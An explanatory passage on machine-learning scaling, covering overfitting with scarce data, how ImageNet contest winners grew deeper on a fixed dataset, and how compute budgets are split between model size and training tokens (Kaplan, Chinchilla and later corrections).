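The amount of data also matters. Belkin and colleagues estimated that an exact fit to ImageNet, with about a million pictures and a thousand categories, might take a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks were far smaller, so the researchers considered the classical curve the better guide for them. Language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, are even further below the size needed for an exact fit, because each token also has tens of thousands of possible values.

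When text is scarce, language models can come closer to overfitting, and the classical argument that larger models need more data to avoid it applies again, as it did in Kim and colleagues' first runs on 200 million tokens.

### A formula for scarce data

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, put the classical argument into a formula for the loss of a neural network. Besides N and D, the number of distinct examples, it uses T, the total number of examples the network processes, counting repeats:

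h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

loss = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

The term a/N^α accounts for having too few parameters, and b/T^β accounts for training too briefly. The overfitting term, c·N^γ/D^δ, grows with the size of the network and shrinks with the size of the dataset. E is the lowest possible loss, and L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every answer equal probability, about 2.30 for ten categories. Since h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, the loss stays between E and L₀. The other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments.

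The best size for a fixed dataset follows in three steps:

1. If training lasts long enough, the T term vanishes and h = a/N^α + c·N^γ/D^δ.
2. Adding a parameter reduces the first term at a rate of α·a/N^(α+1) and increases the second at a rate of γ·c·N^(γ−1)/D^δ.
3. The loss is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives N = (α·a·D^δ/(γ·c))^(1/(α+γ)).

With γ and δ equal to 1, this is the growth rate from the polynomial example. If γ is zero, the overfitting term no longer depends on N, so there is no best size, and the term is a floor that only more data can lower. The value of γ therefore decides whether enlarging a network trained on little data eventually makes it worse or merely stops improving it.

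Bryant and Liu measured γ in four experiments of their own, which varied N, D and T, and in five published sets of language-model runs. The table shows the four experiments and the one published set, released by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, in which most networks saw the same text repeatedly.

| Task and network | Parameters | Distinct examples | γ | Overfitting term with 10 times the parameters |
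|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 13,000–74 million | 10–60,000 | 0.11 | ×1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, ResNets | 84,000–7.5 million | 500–50,000 | 0.11 | ×1.3 |
| Fluid flow through porous material, Fourier neural operators | 90,000–3.2 million | 10–9,000 | 0.00 | ×1.0 |
| Children's stories, transformers | 344,000–28.8 million | 10,000–500 million tokens | 0.03 | ×1.1 |
| Repeated web text, transformers | 7 million–8.7 billion | 100 million–178 billion tokens | 0.79 | ×6.2 |

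In their own experiments, extra parameters did little or no harm. The MNIST networks trained on 60,000 digits did best at about 250,000 parameters. For 2 million tokens of children's stories, the fitted formula gives a best size in the hundreds of millions of parameters. That figure follows from the formula's shape, and the experiment could not have detected it because the largest network they trained was far smaller.

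For the repeated web text, by contrast, the constants give a best size of roughly 600 million parameters for 800 million distinct tokens, and this size grows as D^0.72. These estimates are very uncertain because γ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7, but even at 0.6, multiplying the parameters by ten quadruples the overfitting term.

The formula extrapolates well. Bryant and Liu fitted it without the runs that used the most compute, or without those on the most data, and then predicted the missing runs. It had a lower typical error than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests. Without the overfitting term, its typical error on the MNIST runs rose from about 14 per cent to a factor of two. That comparison doesn't prove that model size is harmful, because the overfitting term is also the only part of the formula that depends on how many distinct examples the network had.

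Their results also conflict with double descent. According to the formula, an infinitely large network trained on a finite dataset learns nothing, whereas in Belkin and colleagues' experiment with fixed random weights, the infinitely large model performed best. Part of the difference may come from Bryant and Liu's measure, the loss on MNIST, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and so can rise even while a network labels more digits correctly. They saw no peak at the threshold, perhaps because they recorded the best loss during training and tested sizes too widely spaced to catch a narrow peak.

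### Doing worse and wasting size

The claim that a larger model needs more data can mean that a large model trained on little data does worse than a smaller one, or that it does no better, so its extra parameters are wasted. People often conflate these two meanings, but they rest on different evidence.

The 1,202-layer network, the MNIST networks with more than 250,000 parameters and the repeated web text all support the claim that large models do worse, as do the peaks in double descent, though only near the threshold. But whether large models do worse depends heavily on the training method. Stronger weight decay reversed the ranking of Kim and colleagues' networks, and early stopping removes most of the peaks.

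The claim that large models waste their size has broader support. It holds in the experiments with γ near zero, and it still held after Kim and colleagues' tuning, when extra parameters helped but by less and less. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformers, going from about 110 million parameters to 1.1 billion on a billion tokens lowers the loss by 5 per cent, and going to 11 billion lowers it by only another 1.4 per cent. Each tenfold increase in size also multiplies the arithmetic per token by about ten, so even where a larger network does no harm, more data is usually the better use of the computation.

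## How the ImageNet contest winners grew deeper on an unchanged dataset

The ImageNet contest, which did much to make deep learning famous, is an exception to the pattern of models and datasets growing together. The contest, formally the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In its main task, entrants trained a program on photographs from 1,000 categories and used it to label 100,000 new photographs. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose true label is not among the program's five best guesses.

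Between 2012 and 2017 the winning networks went from 8 layers to more than 150, and the winning error fell from 16 per cent to 2.3 per cent, while the training images stayed the same. ImageNet (2016) announced in its rules for the 2016 contest that the data for the classification task would "remain unchanged from ILSVRC 2012". For the final year, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,431,167 images. Subtracting 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing leaves 1,281,167 for training.

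### The winners, year by year

The main error figure in the table is for entries that used only the supplied images. Figures in brackets are for the same team's best entry with outside images. A dash marks a figure that the team did not report with its entry.

| Year | Entry | Layers | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 60 million | 0.7 billion | 16.4% (15.3%) |
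| 2013 | Clarifai | – | 65 million | – | 11.7% (11.2%) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 7 million | 1.5 billion | 6.67% |
| 2014, second place | VGG-19 | 19 | 144 million | 19.6 billion | 7.32% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 152 | 60 million | 11.3 billion | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | – | – | – | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet-154 | 154 | – | – | 2.25% |

AlexNet was the first deep network to win, in 2012. Its nearest rival had an error of 26.2 per cent, according to ImageNet's published results. Many histories name ZF Net as the 2013 winner, but ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* puts team ZF third, with 13.5 per cent. The two are easy to confuse because Matthew Zeiler, the Z in ZF, also entered the contest as Clarifai, which won.

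GoogLeNet came from Google, VGG from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, and ResNet-152 from Microsoft. The 2016 winning entry, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, has no single depth because it combined networks of several designs, according to ImageNet. Researchers from Oxford and the Chinese company Momenta won in 2017, and their slides on the ImageNet site describe SENet-154 as a 152-layer network.

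The errors in the table are for ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions the entrants averaged, while the other columns describe one network. The 2015 ensemble had six ResNets, only two of them with 152 layers. Averaging accounts for a good part of the low errors. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues reported in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* that a single GoogLeNet had an error of 10.07 per cent when it processed each picture once. Seven networks that each processed 144 different crops of each picture reached 6.67 per cent, using 1,008 times the arithmetic.

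### Depth is not size

ResNet-152 has nineteen times as many layers as AlexNet but about the same number of parameters, and GoogLeNet has nearly three times as many layers but about a ninth of the parameters. Szegedy and colleagues reported that GoogLeNet had twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet, which would be about 5 million, but the layer sizes they list add up to 6.8 million.

Most of the difference comes from the last few layers. VGG-19 ends with three fully connected layers, and the first connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 units. That layer has 103 million weights, over 70 per cent of the network's total, but does only about half a per cent of the arithmetic because it uses each weight once per image. GoogLeNet instead averages each channel over the whole picture, which leaves 1,024 numbers, so its only fully connected layer needs about a million weights. ResNets end in the same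 way.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the VGG networks, which had 11 to 19 layers. The shallowest had 133 million parameters and the deepest 144 million, so eight extra layers increased the parameter count by only 8 per cent.

GoogLeNet also saves weights by reducing the number of channels before each computationally heavy layer. One of its early layers applies 32 filters, each covering 5 by 5 positions, to an input with 192 channels. Applying them directly would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first combines the 192 channels into 16 with 1-by-1 filters, which takes 3,072 weights. The 5-by-5 filters then need only 12,800, so the two steps together use about a tenth of the weights.

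Depth does not determine the amount of arithmetic either. ResNet-152 takes 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, while VGG-19, with an eighth of the layers, takes 19.6 billion. A slide reused in many lectures on efficient deep learning gives 22.6 billion operations (GFLOP) for ResNet-152 and 1.4 billion for AlexNet. It counts each multiply-add as two operations, whereas He and colleagues counted it as one. By either count, ResNet-152 does about 16 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

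### What made deep networks trainable

Small filters made extra layers cheap. AlexNet's first layer used filters that covered 11 by 11 pixels, whereas VGG used 3-by-3 filters almost everywhere. Three such layers in a row cover a 7-by-7 area, because each layer adds one position on every side. If each layer has K channels going in and K coming out, the counts are:

- three 3-by-3 layers: 3 × (3² × K²) = 27K² weights
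- one 7-by-7 layer: 7² × K² = 49K² weights

A single 7-by-7 layer takes 81 per cent more weights than a stack of three 3-by-3 layers. The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once, which lets it represent more complicated patterns. Simonyan and Zisserman tested the idea by replacing each pair of 3-by-3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5-by-5 layer. The shallower network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its first guess was wrong, was 7 per cent higher.

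Depth also makes gradients hard to control, because the backward pass multiplies the gradient by a factor at every layer. If that factor were always 0.9, a gradient that crossed 150 layers would shrink to about one seven-millionth of its size, and the first layers would hardly learn. If it were 1.1, the gradient would grow to 1.6 million times its size. The 2014 entrants worked around this problem. Simonyan and Zisserman first trained their 11-layer network, then used some of its weights as a starting point for the deeper ones. Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers halfway up GoogLeNet to give the lower layers a gradient from nearby. They later found that the extra classifiers improved the result by only about half a per cent, and that one would have been enough.

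Better random starting weights and batch normalisation largely removed the problem. Batch normalisation takes the outputs of one channel across a mini-batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies by one learned number and adds another, so training can still adjust the range of the outputs. This keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer, and He and colleagues applied it after every convolution. With both methods, networks with tens of layers could at least begin to learn.

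### The degradation experiment

Deeper networks then ran into a different problem, which He and colleagues called degradation. As they added layers to an ordinary network, its accuracy levelled off and then fell. Overfitting was not the cause, because it would have lowered the error on the training images, and that error rose too.

The result is surprising because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. Adding 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged turns a trained 18-layer network into a 34-layer network that gives the same answers. The best 34-layer network is therefore at least as good as the 18-layer one, but training did not produce it.

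He and colleagues suspected that ordinary layers are bad at learning to do nothing. A group of layers has to set its weights precisely to reproduce its input. They therefore added a shortcut that carries the input x around each pair of layers and adds it to their output:

y = F(x) + x

The layers now need to learn only F(x), the change to make to x. Training can make the block pass x on unchanged by pushing the layers' weights towards zero. The shortcut has no weights and requires only one addition per number in x.

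To test the idea, they trained plain and residual networks with 18 and 34 layers, four in all, on the 1.28 million ImageNet images. At each depth, the two versions had the same width and number of parameters and needed essentially the same amount of arithmetic. All four used batch normalisation. The table gives their top-1 error on the 50,000 validation images, with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image.

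| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network slightly worse but cut the error of the residual network, which has shortcuts, by 2.85 points. The plain 34-layer network also had a higher training error than the plain 18-layer one throughout training. At 18 layers, the shortcuts hardly changed the error, although the residual network learned faster at the start.

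He and colleagues checked two other explanations. Gradients in the plain networks kept a healthy size, so vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not explain why.

To go deeper with a reasonable amount of computation, they changed the block from two layers to three. A 1-by-1 layer reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3-by-3 layer works on the 64, and another 1-by-1 layer restores the 256. This takes about 70,000 weights, compared with 1.2 million for two 3-by-3 layers on all 256 channels. The table shows how much the added depth reduced top-5 validation error for single networks.

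| Network | Multiply-adds per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 billion | 5.25% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.6 billion | 4.60% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.3 billion | 4.49% |

The first 51 extra layers cut the error by 0.65 points. The next 51 added about the same amount of arithmetic but cut it by only 0.11 points, so the gains from adding layers on this dataset were already small in 2015. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, the 1,202-layer ResNet did worse than the 110-layer one.

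### Why the networks grew when the data did not

The contest's training set stayed fixed, so new data cannot explain the deeper networks. Depth and the arithmetic per image grew between 2012 and 2015, but the winners' parameter counts did not. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have roughly 50 parameters per training image. The deeper networks are therefore weaker evidence against a link between model size and dataset size than they first appear.

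Some teams did use outside images, but these seem to have helped less over time. Outside images lowered the winning error by 1.1 points in 2012 and by 0.5 points in 2013. In 2017 the team NUS-Qihoo entered both with and without them and did 0.03 points better with them, according to Park and colleagues, while the team BDAT did slightly worse with them. The teams chose different outside data, so the comparison is rough.

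The best-supported explanation for the growth is better optimisation. Kaiming He and colleagues held the images, parameters and arithmetic fixed, and adding shortcuts alone improved their 34-layer network by 3.5 points. Before 2015, adding layers beyond about twenty was likely to make a network worse, but afterwards designers could reliably use more computation by adding layers.

A related explanation is that earlier networks had not learned all they could from the images. Simonyan and Zisserman found that their networks' error stopped falling at 19 layers and suggested that deeper networks might help on larger datasets. One year later, ResNet-152 reached a single-network error of 4.49 per cent on the same dataset, compared with 7.1 per cent for their best network. The plateau at 19 layers came mostly from the design and the training method, and the number of images was not yet the limit.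 In Baidu's text experiments, too, a change of training method alone raised the best model size about tenfold.

Entrants also got more out of the fixed dataset through augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. Clarifai reduced each picture to 256 pixels, cut out a random 224-pixel square and sometimes flipped it. A square picture allows 33 × 33 positions for the cut and two orientations, which gives 2,178 versions. These are nearly identical, so they help far less than 2,178 new pictures would, but they make it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Andrew Howard, who entered the 2013 contest alone, reported that extra transformations let him build larger models without overfitting.

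VGG's results are weak evidence that deeper networks gain more from data augmentation. When Simonyan and Zisserman trained on pictures of one fixed size, the 19-layer network had a top-5 error of 9.0 per cent and the 16-layer network 8.8 per cent. When they resized the pictures at random during training, the 19-layer network's error fell to 8.0 per cent and the 16-layer network's to 8.1 per cent. The differences between the two networks are so small that they could be due to chance.

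Faster processors made the growth practical, but nobody tested their effect separately. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for about a week in 2012, and each VGG network took two to three weeks on four newer GPUs. Kaiming He and colleagues chose ResNet's three-layer block to keep training time manageable. Faster processors explain why researchers could train ResNet-152, but not why it was more accurate than VGG-19, which needed more arithmetic.

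The last winner improved mainly through a new component. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a block that averages each channel over the whole picture and passes the averages through two small fully connected layers. The layers output a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the block multiplies the channel by that number, so the network can adjust the relative strength of its channels for each picture. Adding the block to ResNet-50 lowered its top-5 error from 7.48 to 6.62 per cent, with 0.26 per cent more arithmetic and about 10 per cent more parameters. ResNet-101 without the block reached 6.52 per cent with twice the arithmetic of ResNet-50.

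### What happened when the data grew

Researchers kept using the same images largely because labelling is expensive. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that checking a million images against 1,000 categories would cost 10 million dollars at one cent per question. ImageNet's makers had cut the cost to around 100,000 dollars by grouping the categories, but a dataset a hundred times the size was still too expensive to label by hand.

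Sun and colleagues used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. An algorithm assigned the labels from web pages and user behaviour, and about 20 per cent were wrong. The images fall into 18,291 categories, so the final layer of their ResNet-101 alone had over 36 million parameters. A larger dataset can therefore increase the number of parameters simply by having more categories.

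They trained the network on 50 GPUs for two months, enough for four passes through the images. Then they trained it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks. They compared it with a ResNet-101 first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images or, when the task was ImageNet itself, with one that started from random weights.

- **ImageNet classification.** Top-1 accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent.
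- **Object detection.** In this task, a program has to draw a box around every object in a scene. On COCO, a standard collection of such scenes, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100.

They also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Each tenfold increase in images raised detection scores by about the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at 300 million. The gains came more from the number of images than from finer labels. With 30 million images, a network trained on 941 categories scored 31.2, and one trained on all 18,291 scored 31.9.

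Moving from ImageNet to the 300 million images improved object detection by 3 per cent for ResNet-152 but by only 1.87 per cent for the smaller ResNet-50. Other researchers had earlier trained on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues thought one reason was that those researchers had used shallower networks, AlexNet and VGG. The Flickr photographs were also less varied and had noisier labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

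These results support the link between model size and dataset size in both directions. The smaller network gained less from the added data, and the deeper one had gained little from its extra layers when trained only on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues probably understated the effect of data, because they stopped training after four of about ten planned passes through the images, while the detection score was still rising. Each run also took so long that they had little opportunity to tune the training settings.

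### When to add depth and when to add width

The networks that used the most data were not the deepest. The best ImageNet result that Hu and colleagues listed came from a 101-layer network that other researchers had first trained on about a billion loosely labelled images. Its top-5 error was 2.4 per cent, compared with 3.58 per cent for a single SENet-154 trained only on ImageNet. The 101-layer network was far wider, with 1,536 channels in the 3-by-3 layers of its first group of blocks, compared with 256 in the standard 64×4d design on which SENet-154 is based.

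A convolutional layer has weights for every pair of input and output channels, so doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic, while doubling the depth roughly doubles them. On a fixed dataset, extra depth therefore adds computation with fewer new parameters that could overfit.

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets of many depths, widths and image sizes on ImageNet for 10, 100 or 350 epochs. Adding depth worked better than adding width after 350 epochs, when a network has seen each picture hundreds of times and can overfit. Width worked better after 10 epochs, and at 100 the better choice depended on the image size. They advised adding depth where overfitting is possible and width otherwise. They also raised the top-1 accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0 to 82.2 per cent using better training methods alone,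 which shows that networks could still learn more from the same pictures four years after the contest ended.

Large language models have kept residual connections, which carry the signal through every block of a transformer, but they grow in width as well as depth. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 blocks, and the one with 405 billion has 126. The width also quadruples, from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers per token. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, most of the fiftyfold increase in parameters comes from width.

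## How a computing budget fixes both sizes

Each parameter in a language model adds arithmetic for every token the model trains on, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Two formulas, one for the loss and one for the computation that training requires, give the best combination of model size and dataset size. They imply that both sizes should grow with the budget, but how fast each should grow depends on constants that researchers have to measure. The two best-known measurements, from 2020 and 2022, differed widely, and in 2026 researchers were still correcting the methods behind them.

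### One formula for the loss and one for the cost

The usual formula for the loss has three parts:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments.

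With the model size N fixed, the loss approaches a floor as the dataset size D grows, and with D fixed, it approaches a different floor as N grows. In the formula, enlarging the model never raises the loss, so the formula can describe wasted parameters but not overfitting.

The cost of training a transformer is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where C is measured in FLOPs. For each token, the forward pass uses nearly every parameter in one multiply-add, which is 2 FLOPs. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOPs, which makes 6 per parameter per token. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. The approximation leaves out the arithmetic for comparing the tokens of a passage with one another. That work has no parameters of its own, and it is a small share of the total unless the model is narrow and reads long passages.

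### Deriving the best split

For a given budget, choosing N also fixes D, so the problem has only one unknown.

1. The cost formula gives D = C/(6N). Putting this into the loss formula gives L∞ + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.
2. As N rises, the middle term falls at a rate of α·A/N^(α+1), and the last term rises at a rate of β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1).
3. The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal. Multiplying both by N turns this condition into α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
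4. Solving for N and then for D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (α·A/(β·B))^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents on C add up to 1, and both are positive whenever α and β are. A larger budget should therefore always go toward both a larger model and more data. If α and β are equal, each size grows as the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the computation doubles both the parameters and the tokens.

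If the exponents α and β differ, the size whose term shrinks more slowly has to grow faster. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, for example, the number of parameters N grows as C^0.75 and the dataset size D as C^0.25, because adding parameters reduces the loss so slowly that the model needs many more of them.

### Two measurements that disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best way to split a computing budget C between model size N and dataset size D. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, most of them for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, and worked out which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of computation. After a correction for batch size, the best N grew as C^0.73, so D grew as C^0.27. They advised developers to train very large models and stop well before the loss levels off. This split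 is separate from their rule for avoiding overfitting, in which D grows as N^0.74.

Developers of large language models then mostly added parameters. The table uses figures collected in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
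| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann's team at Google's DeepMind trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The learning rate usually falls during training, and the team matched this schedule to the length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model.

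"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best split of a computing budget between model size and dataset size in three ways. The first was to train each model size for four different lengths of time and pick the lowest loss at every level of computation. The second was to train models of many sizes on each of nine fixed budgets and fit a parabola to each budget's losses to find the lowest point. The third was to fit a loss formula to all the runs together.

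| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest points of the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parabolas at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With a hundred times the budget, the 2020 exponents give 100^0.73, or about 29, times the parameters and only 3.5 times the data. The 2022 exponents give about ten times as much of each. Starting from a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the 2020 exponents give 29 billion parameters and 70 billion tokens, and the 2022 exponents give 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

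Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 2020 rule with their own at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. The 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The larger test used the computing budget of Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher was trained on. By the 6ND formula, training Gopher took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs and training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23.

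| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It was also cheaper to run because it had a quarter as many parameters.

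Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than how it split the computing budget. It used a newer version of the optimiser, a slightly different vocabulary and a different mix of texts. Because it trained on more text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues considered this less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench. They had only these two runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. Even so, gains of 8 to 11 points on broad tests are large for a model a quarter of the size, and Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted the direction of the result from smaller runs.

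### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. A short run that stops partway through a long schedule ends while the learning rate is still high, so its loss is higher than it would be with a schedule of the right length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first copied the 2020 set-up as closely as they could, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

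| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before their batch-size correction.

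The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this computation, which hardly matters for a large model but makes up as much as about 90 per cent of the total in the smallest ones. Small models therefore appeared to need less computation than they did. This made the estimated best model size too low for small computing budgets, so the fitted growth of model size with budget was too steep.

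Warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, also pushed the best size down at small budgets. In 2020 it lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets the best run would have ended during or soon after warm-up, so small models had to process extra tokens to get past it.

The batch size was also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian's team chose a batch size and learning rate for each model, the exponent fell to 0.50. They reached this value with a constant learning rate, so they did not need to match the schedule to each run. Matching the schedule had moved the exponent by only 0.03.

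Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each vocabulary entry. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took the 2022 loss formula, counted parameters as the 2020 paper did, over the same range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five networks of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

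The two accounts explain the 2020 result differently. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimiser settings but put back the miscounted last layer and the long warm-up, they got 0.72, close to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song reached a similar figure from the counting problem alone. Both groups found that the schedule mattered little, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the 2020 result to models that had not trained to convergence. The errors were all largest in small models, so the 2020 exponent mostly reflects experiments at a scale where fixed overheads distort the comparison.

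### Corrections to the 2022 result

The 2022 estimates also contained a mistake. The fit of the loss formula implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured points in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

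L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This gives an exponent of 0.51 for N and about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Stopping early also explains why they reported a margin of only 0.001 on the exponent. Besiroglu estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

According to the corrected formula, Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla's budget, the best split is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which makes the parameter term 0.080 and the data term 0.076. For Gopher, the parameter term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.132. Gopher's predicted loss is only 0.026 higher than that of the best split, but loss falls so slowly with computation that a well-balanced model could match Gopher with about half the FLOPs.

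*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek and many other developers have used. The true curve of loss against model size is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola usually lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. With the 2022 constants and tested model sizes up to 16 times too large or too small, the error is about 4 per cent. It grows much larger if the tested sizes are not centred on the best one.

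Using the points in Meta's published chart for Llama 3, Czech's team estimated that the parabola method recommended about 60 per cent too many tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. The estimated waste was only 6.5 per cent of the budget, or roughly 1.4 million dollars, because the loss is nearly flat around the best split. When the team removed the badly centred points, the parabola method agreed with a direct fit of the formula.

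They recommend the direct fit, but it can go wrong too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts the fitting program from each point of a grid and keeps the best result. The grid for the original formula has 4,500 points. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of training runs in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two terms then shrink at nearly the same rate, and no fit can separate their effects. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 covered too narrow a range of ratios to pass their test. The 2022 runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily.

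The choice of fit matters even with good data. The original fit to the 2022 runs gave an exponent of 0.45 for N, Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 from the same runs, and Czech and colleagues got 0.57 from only those below 10^21 FLOPs. With a hundred times the budget, the number of parameters would grow by factors of 8, 11 and 14, respectively. The uncertainty is considerable, but all three factors are far below the 29 given by the 2020 rule.

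### The best split depends on the data

The derivation does not require α and β to be equal, and their values are different for other kinds of data. The table shows how much each size should grow when the budget grows a hundredfold. The figures for web text and program code are from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the one for particle jets is from *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026). The rest are from Czech and colleagues' list of published exponents.

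| Data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences, filling in hidden parts | 0.78 | 0.23 | ×36 | ×2.9 |
| Protein sequences, predicting the next part | 0.58 | 0.42 | ×14 | ×7 |
| Program code | 0.53 | 0.47 | ×11 | ×9 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.50 | ×10 | ×10 |
| Images and video | 0.37 | 0.63 | ×5.5 | ×18 |
| Particle jets, after varied pretraining | 0.22 | 0.78 | ×2.8 | ×36 |

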